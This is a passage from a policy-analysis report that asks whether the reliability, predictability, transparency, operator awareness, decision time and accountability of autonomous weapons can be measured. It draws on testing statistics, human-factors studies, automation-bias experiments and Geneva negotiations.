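The call returns to a premise of the 2016 paper, that a person is not in control if they press a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should. It also resembles the 2013 condition, which Article 36 had dropped by 2016, that an operator know why a computer suggested a specific object as a target. That condition suits a system that gives an analyst a list of names or buildings. Traceability could restore part of that condition if it lets the analyst see which data led to each recommendation.

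In 2016, Article 36 used "transparency" to mean that users could understand their weapon. In 2026, it also wanted governments to be open about their targeting systems. The right to refuse the use of personal data was also new. Article 36 argued that the systems encourage surveillance, may rely on biased data and treat people "en masse as objects".

The proposed rules set no minimum standard for human judgement. If an analyst spends two minutes checking a recommendation and approves it, it is unclear whether the AI was the "primary basis" for the decision. Article 36 wrote that the pattern so far was more attacks with little human evaluation, but its call included no figures to support this. Article 36 did not accept that possible future benefits for civilians could outweigh harm that was already happening.

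Article 36 also urged states to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at the November 2026 conference. It had warned after the 2025 session that Russia, the United States or others would probably block that step, and JURIST reports that it was blocked. A treaty based on the current draft would not cover systems that only recommend targets unless states widened its definition.

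## Can predictability, reliability and transparency be tested?

In 2017 Article 36 wanted weapon reviewers to see performance data from realistic trials, but it did not say how many trials are enough or what result is acceptable. Statistics can be used to work out how many trials are enough to test reliability. Predictability and transparency are harder to test, partly because people use each word in several senses.

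### How many trials does reliability take?

Testers can measure reliability by using a weapon repeatedly and counting the failures. But a perfect record can give false reassurance, because a weapon that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten trials in a row.

Consider a weapon that fails once in every 100 uses. Its chance of working once is 0.99, and its chance of working n times in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. At 299 trials this falls just below 0.05. If a weapon gets through 299 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, because a weapon with a higher rate would have such a run less than one time in 20. For any other failure rate p, they need the smallest n for which

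(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one trial fails, the number required rises from 299 to 473. If each trial destroys a $100,000 munition (an invented price), 299 trials would destroy about $30 million worth of munitions, and 2,995 trials about $300 million worth.

The result holds only for conditions like those of the trials. If testers run 270 trials in clear weather and 29 in fog, and the weapon succeeds in all of them, they have shown a failure rate below 1 per cent for that mix of weather. The fog trials alone show only that the failure rate in fog is below 10 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent in each of ten kinds of surroundings, testers would need 2,990 trials. The problem is worse in war because an enemy who discovers that the weapon fails in fog will try to fight in fog.

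If a software update changes the code after trial 200, testers also have to decide whether the first 200 trials still count. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, compared the Pentagon's testing policies with leading companies' practices. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends wider use of those practices, which include testing a product repeatedly as it develops. Repeated testing is a good way to find faults early, but many of the results are for versions that have since been replaced.

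Testers also have to define failure. The munition that accepted 40 of 100 lorries as targets may have worked as designed, since the lorries' engines matched its heat pattern. A trial that counts only duds and crashes would record no failures. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the American directive on these weapons, defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, a definition that covers the lorries. To count these engagements separately from malfunctions, testers have to include lorries in the trial.

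No formula determines what failure rate is acceptable. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 launches would produce about ten failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a failed munition falls harmlessly into the sea or hits a bus.

### Two things to predict

"Predictable" can mean that a weapon will perform in service as it did in trials, or that someone can tell what it will do in a particular place on a particular day. A weapon can be predictable in the first sense and still do something its user did not expect.

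The munition from the last section accepted 95 of 100 armoured vehicles as well as the 40 lorries. Assume that these rates never change, which makes it perfectly predictable in the first sense. Assume also that it encounters vehicles at random until it accepts one.

| Vehicles in the area | Chance that it hits an armoured vehicle |
|---|---|
| Nine armoured vehicles, one lorry | 96% |
| One armoured vehicle, nine lorries | 21% |

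The weapon and its test scores are the same in both rows. A commander who knows the scores but not the traffic cannot tell which row applies, so the weapon's manual could not give a single figure for predictability.

In practice the rates do change. If hot weather raised the lorries' figure from 40 to 80, the chance in the second row would drop to 12 per cent. If engineers specified the heat pattern themselves, they can at least list what might disturb it, such as sunshine on a lorry's bonnet, and test for that. If software learned the profile from examples, there may be nobody who knows which features matter, so testers could run thousands of trials without varying the condition that causes its errors.

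*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) traces unpredictable results partly to poor, scarce or biased data. If the training pictures include few lorries from the country where the war is fought, a test set drawn from the same pictures will have the same gap, so the software may score well on the test despite it.

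UNIDIR's September 2020 study *The Black Box, Unlocked* examines what makes military AI predictable and understandable and how the two are related, according to the summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*. One connection is that people can work out where a system is likely to go wrong if they understand how it recognises a target. Without that understanding, they can only extrapolate from past results.

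Testers could still measure predictability in the second sense by asking people to predict what the weapon will attack. They could show a commander's staff the map and surveillance pictures for a place where the weapon has never been, have them write down their predictions, and then run the trial. The score would depend on the staff and their information as well as the weapon, so a different staff might do worse.

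Testers can more easily check whether a weapon stays within its limits on time and area. The American directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator before it continues. Testers can record where and when each attack ends, and they again need 299 trials. These tests make the time and area of an attack predictable, but not what the weapon hits within those limits.

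### Inspection, explanation and understanding

Transparency has the least settled meaning of the three properties. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, finds that the term can cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. A test of "transparency" could therefore measure predictability and reliability again. Three narrower questions are more useful: whether experts can inspect the system, whether it can explain its own results, and whether its user understands it.

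Inspection is the simplest to check. Auditors can ask for the software, the training data and the record of a particular strike, and see whether they can reconstruct what happened. But a neural network may consist of millions of numbers, and an auditor who can read all of them may still not know why it classified a lorry as a tank.

Systems that explain themselves are an attempt to solve this. *Managing Expectations*, from the Indian think tank ORF, reports that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began a programme in 2016 to develop "glass box" AI that its operators could understand. But an explanation can be wrong even when the result is right. If a system's explanation is that it recognised a tank by its turret, testers can cover the turret in the picture and run the system again. If its confidence stays the same, the turret was probably not the reason.

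*AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law of war centre, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Trials could show that the process tells tanks from lorries in the conditions tested. An explanation matters more for judging whether it would also do so elsewhere.

Article 36 was mainly concerned with the user's understanding. Roff and Moyes wanted designers to have "the practical user" in mind, not an ideal user in a laboratory, so a fair test would use ordinary crews with ordinary training. Examiners could show each crew member 50 recordings from trials, pause each one before the weapon acts, and ask whether it will attack.

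The choice of recordings affects what a score means. If the weapon attacks in 40 of the 50, a soldier who doesn't understand the weapon can score 40 by answering "attack" every time. If it attacks in 25, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and a guesser has only about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 32. But a soldier with 32 right answers has misjudged the weapon 18 times. The score needed to show that a soldier is not guessing is much lower than the score anyone should want from a person about to launch the weapon.

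Such a test costs little compared with firing 299 munitions. The examiners could also give half the soldiers the system's explanations and see whether that half does better. It is harder to find out from public documents whether an armed force tests its crews this way. The American directive requires the services to certify that operators have been trained, and to review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations. It does not require this kind of test.

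### What the American directive requires

The American directive is more useful to an assessor than the Geneva expert group's drafts, which call for testing in general terms. As of late September 2026, the directive's latest version was the one that took effect on 25 January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the update President Trump ordered in June was due within 90 days, with annual reviews after that.

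The 2023 version requires hardware and software checks and realistic trials for every weapon the directive covers. Testers must consider enemies who adapt and take countermeasures, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. The directive does not cover mines.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The first time, the officials verify that there are plans to establish the weapon's reliability "to a sufficient standard", in keeping with the harm an unintended engagement could do. The second time, they verify that testers have assessed its performance in realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Some weapons, including supervised defences against incoming missiles, don't need this approval but still need the tests.

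Testing continues after a weapon enters service. The directive uses the term "operating state" for activities such as searching or attacking, and a matrix that describes how the system can move between states. If an update adds a state, testers have to find out how the weapon behaves in it. If the update changes the matrix, they may have to repeat the operational tests for the whole system. This is a practical way to test predictability for a weapon with a few well-defined states. It helps less with learned software, because what the weapon accepts as a target may change with the weather while it remains in the "searching" state.

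The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons function as anticipated, but does not itself specify a level of confidence, such as 95 per cent, or an acceptable failure rate. Scharre (2023) points out that this phrase replaced the word "ensure" and calls it "a softer requirement". It is also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will never fail. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. Learned software has to be robust "according to design requirements", so if those requirements are modest, the software can meet them without being very robust.

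Instead, the directive assigns the job to officials. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, and of "concrete, testable requirements" for all parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For the AI parts, the under secretary is to work with the department's AI office on testable versions of the department's ethical principles, which include reliability and traceability. The directive sets no deadline for any of this. Procedures for operational tests are in a separate manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024).

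| Property | Evidence | Method | Pass mark in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Failures and unintended engagements | Repeated realistic trials | "Acceptable levels"; officials are to set thresholds |
| Predictability, compared with trials | Changes in behaviour after an update or in new surroundings | Monitoring and new tests | "Sufficient confidence" |
| Predictability in a given place | Predictions checked against what the weapon does | Not specified | Consistent with the commander's intentions |
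| Transparency to experts | Data sources, design documents, records | Audit | "Auditable", with no standard |
| Transparency to users | What trained operators understand | Demonstration before the weapon enters service | "Readily understandable", with no score |

The deputy defence secretary may waive the senior approvals if there is an urgent military need. Testing is still required under a waiver, but senior officials no longer decide whether the results are good enough.

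In June 2026 Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update of the directive could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what would offset the danger if the new version compressed testing. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 GAO report in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's existing AI guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition.

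### Who gets to see the results?

It is mostly secret whether anyone has applied these tests to a particular weapon and what the results were, so outsiders may have no way to learn its failure rate. Roff and Moyes wrote in 2016 that much of what people know about the capabilities of autonomous weapons is "either classified or speculative". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who would not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

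Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who read that a sensor works in the desert but not among buildings would know where to fight. Even the figure for lorries is sensitive, because an enemy could learn from it that an old lorry with its engine running makes a cheap decoy.

Defenders of the system can reply that a test need not be public to be independent, since officials with security clearance can check the data. At the Pentagon, this is the job of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. But Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that, according to GAO, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks for new weapons in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that oversight. Legis1, also drawing on GAO, reports that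 a reorganisation cut the staff who evaluate individual weapons, and that a work stoppage on a contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. These figures cover all kinds of weapons, so they don't show how many autonomous weapons went without independent testing. They still weaken the defenders' reply, because officials need time and access to the data to check it.

GAO's auditors can examine secret programmes and publish whether officials followed the rules, without revealing how to defeat the weapon. A government could similarly announce its pass mark and the number of trials in advance, then let a cleared auditor report only whether the weapon passed. Other governments would still have to trust the auditor, which would be hard for an adversary.

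Outsiders can occasionally run a test. Researchers at Loughborough tested whether a skipping child could set off an anti-vehicle mine, and all they needed to know about the mine was the pressure that triggers it. To run a similar test on a weapon with a learned target profile, they would need a copy of its software.

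## Can a user's information and time to act be measured?

A weapon can pass every technical trial and still leave its user with too little information or time. To find this out, testers have to examine how people work with the machine, which is the subject of human factors research. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) reports that a NATO research group combined the two elements in one definition, which says that control requires that humans can make informed choices in sufficient time to influence the system. Researchers can measure how informed a choice is and how long it takes, but they have rarely tried to specify how much information or time is sufficient.

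### What the user knows

Researchers call a person's grasp of what is going on around them situation awareness. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends Mica Endsley's model, which has three levels: perceiving things, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. An operator targeting a tank might see another vehicle on a screen, understand that it is a school bus, and project that it will be next to the tank when the munition arrives.

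The best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), uses a simulator. Testers stop the simulation at a random moment, hide the displays and question the operator. They know the right answers because they wrote the scenario, so they can calculate the percentage of correct answers. In a rival method called SPAM, the simulation keeps running. The operator learns that a question is waiting, accepts it in a quiet moment, and gets a better score for a faster correct answer. This is less disruptive, but operators are probably more likely to miss a mistaken strike when they are busy.

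The choice of questions matters as much as the method. Testers are supposed to base them on interviews with experts about what a person in that job has to know. If every question counts equally, an operator who answers 18 out of 20 correctly scores 90 per cent, even if the two wrong answers concerned the school bus and a clinic. Some techniques therefore take the importance of each answer into account.

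It is harder to measure whether an operator is aware of civilians outside the sensor's view. If all the questions are about what was on the screen, an operator can get a perfect score without knowing that a family is sheltering in a barn. Testers could put the family in the scenario and ask who is in the barn. "I don't know" would then be a much better answer than "nobody", although both would be marked wrong in a simple count of correct answers. Some techniques also record how confident operators are in their answers, which would distinguish the two.

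If nobody watches a weapon after launch, the test has to come before launch and focus on projection, meaning the ability to predict what will happen. Testers who ask a commander's staff to predict what the weapon will attack could also ask them how many civilian vehicles will enter the area in the next two hours.

Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier, but Green and colleagues cite research in which ratings from a popular survey did not predict scores on factual questions. Surveys still make up most of the measurement in American operational tests, the last trials before a weapon enters service. Green and colleagues call the practice "inconsistent and rarely objective". One reason is that testers can't freeze a live exercise without making it unrealistic, so the paper suggests adding short simulator sessions. It also suggests checking the reports units send to commanders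 against what was really there, though nobody has validated this as a measure of awareness.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, identified 38 measurement tools, few of them well validated. SAGAT had the most evidence behind it but was awkward to use. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) examined the more basic question of whether situation awareness captures what makes people perform well. That question matters less here, because a commander who knew about the clinic and fired anyway made a terrible decision but did not lack information.

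A test would need separate questions about the weapon and its surroundings, because questions about the surroundings don't show whether a user understands the weapon. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility for civilian harm, warns that operators of complex AI systems may lose their understanding of both the system and the situation.

### Counting the seconds

To stop a mistaken strike, an operator has to notice it, understand it, decide and act, and the order then has to reach the weapon. The operator is in time if

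n + u + d + s + l ≤ T

where

- n is the time to notice that something needs attention,
- u is the time to understand what the weapon is about to hit,
- d is the time to decide,
- s is the time to give the order to stop,
- l is the delay on the link, and
- T is the time between the first warning and the last moment at which the weapon can still break off.

Suppose the circling munition from the earlier sections gives its operator 12 seconds to act. On average, the operator needs two seconds to notice, four to understand, three to decide and one to press the button, and the link adds one more second. That makes 11 seconds, which leaves one to spare.

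Averages are misleading here. If the total varies from case to case with a standard deviation of two seconds, in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the operator will be too late in about 31 per cent of cases. To be in time in 95 per cent of them, the operator would need a warning about 14.3 seconds ahead. Watching two munitions makes this worse. If both find a target at the same moment, the operator needs about 19 seconds to stop both, and the second one will already have struck. (All these figures are invented.)

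A designer could give people more time by asking for their decision earlier. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) explains that exercising control in advance leaves more time for moral deliberation, but that information about the context becomes less accurate the further ahead people decide. An assessor therefore can't set a minimum time without also asking how quickly the information goes out of date.

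### A fast decision may not be much of a decision

Testers can record most of these steps with a clock, a camera and the system's own logs. Deciding is harder to assess, because a short decision time could mean that the operator is skilled or isn't really deciding.

An experiment with delivery drones shows the problem. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people each watched ten simulated flights. Thirty seconds into each flight, an alarm sounded. Participants then had ten seconds to take in the situation and up to seven more to choose an action. An AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from.

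People with only one action left decided faster and more accurately than anyone else, but felt less responsible for a crash. They could still refuse that action, but across all the groups people rejected every available action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. An assessor who looked only at speed and accuracy would rate the group with the least to decide highest. Faas and colleagues found no such differences between two, four and six actions, which suggests that a system can narrow the options without much harm as long as it leaves a real choice. But they measured how responsible people felt, not how much control they had.

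Van der Waa and colleagues studied control more directly, although they did not score decision time or awareness. Seven health professionals assigned simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home treatment. They worked first alone, then with a program that gave advice, one that shared out the patients, and one that made every decision. They thought aloud as they worked and gave interviews afterwards.

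Most felt in control when the program only advised them. When it handled some of the patients itself, five found it hard to keep an overview, partly because the program could fill a bed they were counting on. Everyone was uncomfortable when they could not overrule it. The program explained its reasoning, but several people had no time to read the explanations. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. This raises a problem for the idea that explanations make a weapon easier to control. The study had seven participants, who all tried the designs in the same order, so it can't show how common the problem is.

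Van der Waa and colleagues also noted that no validated questionnaire existed for measuring control in such teams. Three years later, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, observed that the existing quantitative measures of meaningful human control were all subjective. They proposed counting how often an operator steps in when a robot wrongly keeps a moral decision for itself:

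hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

For a weapon, the hit rate is the share of mistaken strikes that the operator stops, so an operator who stops 45 of 50 has a hit rate of 90 per cent. An operator who stops every strike, mistaken or not, scores 100 per cent, so an armed force would also want to count how often operators stop strikes that were not mistaken.

Five experts discussed the proposal in a focus group. They all thought that misses caused by overload were a sign of insufficient control, even if the operator had the authority to intervene. This is a useful answer to governments that cite a stop button as evidence of control. The experts also discussed a different, subjective scale, and thought designers should aim for the highest score possible rather than a minimum. That advice is good for a designer but not for a weapon reviewer, who has to approve or reject the weapon.

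### Do people check what the machine tells them?

People sometimes rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, which researchers call automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Both matter for the third element, because an operator with enough time may still not use that time to judge.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, which they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

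People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to defer, though switching is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice might have been right. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. Horowitz and Kahn report a single effect for difficulty, which covers both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the separate effect of having three fewer seconds isn't clear.

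A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), used the same task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Using a model, the researchers estimated that the rates when the advice was wrong were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

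This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the public, although the difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for this.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Yet their count of 516 trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with advice, which gives roughly 519. They therefore seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed. If so, a cadet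 whose first answer was right, and who kept it after the AI agreed, would count as having rejected correct advice.

People may defer more when the task is to decide whether to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people simulated control of an armed drone and had to tell enemy combatants from civilians. There were 558 participants, according to the Houston Herald. According to UC Merced's own account, *Study*, they let robots sway their judgement despite being told that the advice could be wrong. The advice was in fact random. However, the participants were not trained crews, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

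### Air defence crews

Crews have worked with automated weapons for decades. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied air defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces use, and concluded that human control over some targeting decisions had become effectively meaningless. They attributed this to the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks, and the demands placed on operators. As machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, a role that was small but "impossibly complex".

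Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems qualitatively and looked more closely at four that were involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. This is good evidence that control can fail in these ways, but it can't show how often, because the closer study is of failures. They did not time operators or test their awareness. The study is also not wholly independent of Article 36, since Moyes and Brehm commented on drafts.

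The accidents also had different causes. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame them partly on errors in the automated identification of aircraft and on a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Giving a person the final decision would have helped in the Patriot accidents only if that person had checked the system, and it contributed to the *Vincennes* accident.

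Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators have a functional understanding of the weapon, "sufficient" situational understanding, and the capacity to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions. The first two closely resemble Article 36's information element. The third covers something that element leaves out, because a crew could have good information and still approve whatever the screen shows. But "sufficient" is no easier to measure in their proposal than in Article 36's paper.

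### Seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known claim about decision time concerns Lavender, an Israeli AI system that recommended people as targets in Gaza. A passage quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) says that the system identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. Operators formally approved or rejected each one, but reports suggested that many came to trust the system so much that they approved its suggestions very quickly. Press reports in 2024 described approvals that took seconds.

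The Israeli army denied that a machine was choosing its targets and said that analysts had to examine each one independently. Kahn and colleagues also call the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals take about 206 hours; at ten minutes each, they take almost 6,200. An army that wants thousands of targets quickly therefore has a strong reason to keep each check short, whether or not the Israeli army did so. Time-stamped logs could show how long each file was open, but an analyst might have studied the person for a week beforehand, or left the file open while doing something else.

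The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer would not reassure Article 36, which in 2026 called on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations. If commanders order analysts to accept targets above a certain confidence level, an analyst who obeys shows no automation bias. Any error would be in the order, and tests of individual operators would not detect it, so an assessor would also have to read the procedures.

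### Has anyone set a minimum?

| Mark | Information | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Correct answers about the weapon and its surroundings | Seconds needed, seconds available, missed interventions |
| Method | Paused simulations with questions | Timed trials with a realistic workload |
| Pass mark | No public minimum score | No public minimum time or hit rate |
| Applied | American tests measure awareness, mostly by survey | Experiments, but no published result for a particular weapon |

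American testing commonly requires a new system to maintain or improve its crew's situation awareness. This is the nearest thing to a pass mark, but it only compares the new system with the old one. If crews of the old system could answer half the questions, crews of the new one could meet the requirement by also answering half.

No state or international body appears to have published an absolute minimum for a user's information or time to act. The Geneva expert group's draft of May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, called for measures to reduce automation bias "as much as possible" but gave no figure. According to Nordic Defence Sector, a 2026 NATO research report found broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary, but GovCon Exec adds that views differ on how to define and implement it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (November 2026), a report on people who direct swarms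 of robots, still listed how to tell meaningful control from merely procedural control as an open question.

A state could set a minimum for each weapon and use. A single minimum for all weapons would make little sense, because a ship's crew facing a missile has less time than a commander planning a strike on a bridge. The state might require that operators catch more than 19 in 20 mistaken strikes. By the same calculation as for reliability, operators would have to catch 59 mistaken strikes in a row to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Testers should spread these over many operators, because 59 successes by one skilled operator would be weak evidence about the others.

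The mistakes would also have to be rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who sees a mistake every two minutes will stay alert, so a quick test would overstate the crew's performance. With one mistake an hour, the 59 trials would take 59 hours.

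## Can accountability be checked in advance?

Courts and inquiries hold people to account after an attack, but a weapon reviewer has to judge Article 36's fourth element before anyone has used the weapon. Roff and Moyes called accountability "an ex post process", meaning one that comes after the event. A reviewer can't observe a trial that may never take place. She can check whether the things a trial would need are already there:

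- a named person responsible for each decision,
- records from which investigators can reconstruct an attack, and
- a legal route by which a court can make someone answer for it.

An armed force may have one of these without the others. For example, it might log every second of an engagement and still find that no offence covers what happened.

### A name for each decision

Suppose the circling munition from the earlier sections hits a lorry full of farm workers. An engineer designed the heat pattern it uses to identify targets. An official accepted the trial report, in which 40 of 100 lorries matched that pattern. A staff officer chose the search area, a commander ordered the launch, and an operator watched the screen without calling off the attack.

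A reviewer would want a list that names one person or post for each of these decisions. She could test it by describing the incident to several members of the unit and asking each separately who was responsible for what. UNIDIR scheduled four workshops for delegates during the September session, with realistic scenarios and questions about the law, according to the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Similar scenarios would suit this test.

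The list has to cover inaction too, because Roff and Moyes wanted to be able to identify who could have intervened when nobody did. If two operators share a screen, for example, each may believe the other is watching it. A list would also make it harder to shift blame. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) points out that the operator and the programmer both give the weapon something like orders, so each could accuse the other.

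No international text seems to require such a list. The Geneva expert group's December 2025 draft required individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command, but a chain of command only shows who gives orders to whom, so it would not identify who accepted the trial report. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Ukraine considered adding accountability for development and acquisition but decided that the paragraph on legal reviews already covered it. That seems doubtful, because a legal review establishes whether a weapon is lawful and does not identify who answers for its design.

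At the same sitting, Peru and Mozambique defended the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Mozambique added that "increased autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility or accountability". The principle rules out the defence that the software did it. In the case of the lorry, this means the munition cannot be held responsible, which leaves five people who could be.

### Records of an attack

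To reconstruct the strike on the lorry, investigators would need to know which version of the software was running, what limits the commander had set, what the sensor detected, what the operator saw and who approved each step. Testers can check whether the records are good enough by giving the records of a trial to investigators who did not watch it, then comparing the investigators' account with what happened. They could use trials they are running anyway. By the same arithmetic as for reliability, if 29 accounts in a row were correct, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the records are sufficient more than nine times in ten.

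A munition that explodes destroys its own memory, so it has to send its data before the strike. If the enemy jams the link, the data do not arrive and the operator cannot call off the attack. The attacks people control least may therefore leave the worst records.

Delegates in Geneva used the relevant word, "traceable", in different senses. Britain took it to mean reconstructing how an AI system reached its output, while others connected it with finding a responsible person. The lorry case requires both, since a software log might show why the munition accepted the lorry as a target, but a signed order would be needed to show who chose the area.

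According to Human Rights Watch, an earlier draft required effects to be traceable "to those responsible for their use". The group objected when the phrase disappeared. Even that wording would have served the users, and it did not mention investigators or victims. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that some participants in a January 2026 consultation also regretted the loss of the language on traceability. Stop Killer Robots suggested moving it to the passage on understanding a weapon's effects, which would again make traceability mainly an aid to users, while Mexico tied traceability to accountability.

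The chair restored the word in his July draft, but his summary of the adopted report, in a United Nations transcript, does not mention it. The December draft had contained a duty to investigate incidents, which is hard to do without records, but no duty to keep records. The Pentagon's directive goes a little further by calling for "auditable" technology.

Whether accountability can be checked also depends on who may read the records. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal" from the clause on investigations, and Ukraine denied that the duty to investigate falls exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. But according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record on the last day that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. An inspector inside the defence ministry could still check a learned target profile, but an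 outside investigator might have to rely on the ministry's account of it.

### The accountability gap

International law sets its firmest requirements for legal accountability. As Human Rights Watch explains, the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I oblige states to prosecute grave breaches, such as deliberately attacking civilians, and human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy. In 2015, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that these duties would often go unmet for "fully autonomous weapons", by which they meant weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

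1. A crime requires both an act and a guilty mind. A weapon can attack civilians, but it cannot intend to. International courts generally try only human beings, and punishment would mean nothing to a machine.
2. The person who launches the weapon is directly responsible if she uses it to commit a crime on purpose. In most cases she would not have foreseen the unlawful strike.
3. That leaves command responsibility, under which a superior answers for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. This doctrine does not fit a machine.
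4. Civil claims for damages would also usually fail.
5. In many cases, therefore, nobody would answer for the harm.

Human Rights Watch supports the third step by going through the doctrine's four conditions.

| Condition | Difficulty with an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|
| A subordinate has committed a crime | A machine has no guilty mind, so it commits no crime |
| The superior knew or had reason to know | She may have had no warning before the first unlawful strike |
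| She failed to prevent or punish it | Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast to stop |
| She had effective control | She may have lost the link, or the weapon may have malfunctioned |

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. Rank alone is not enough, so a general who is formally in charge of a weapon but cannot stop it would not meet the test.

The condition on knowledge is less of an obstacle than it seems. Human Rights Watch asks whether an unlawful strike by one robot would put a commander on notice about only that robot or about every robot of the same model. It surely should put the commander on notice about every robot that runs the same software, since they share its faults. A soldier's crime is much weaker evidence about the other soldiers in his unit. Still, several robots could make the same mistake before anyone learned that the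 first had made it.

Human Rights Watch focused its analysis of civil claims on the United States because American courts are unusually open to lawsuits. Even there, the government is largely immune from claims over its choice of weapons, its combat activities and acts abroad. The heirs of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down could not sue the American government, and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon was immune too. A manufacturer is also protected if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company did not hide a known danger. Identifying the official who signed the specification therefore matters more when an armed force specifies a weapon closely.

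A fund could compensate victims without proof of fault, as some countries do for vaccine injuries. Human Rights Watch thought this would help the victims but would not count as accountability, because nobody would be blamed or deterred.

### Is the commander liable anyway?

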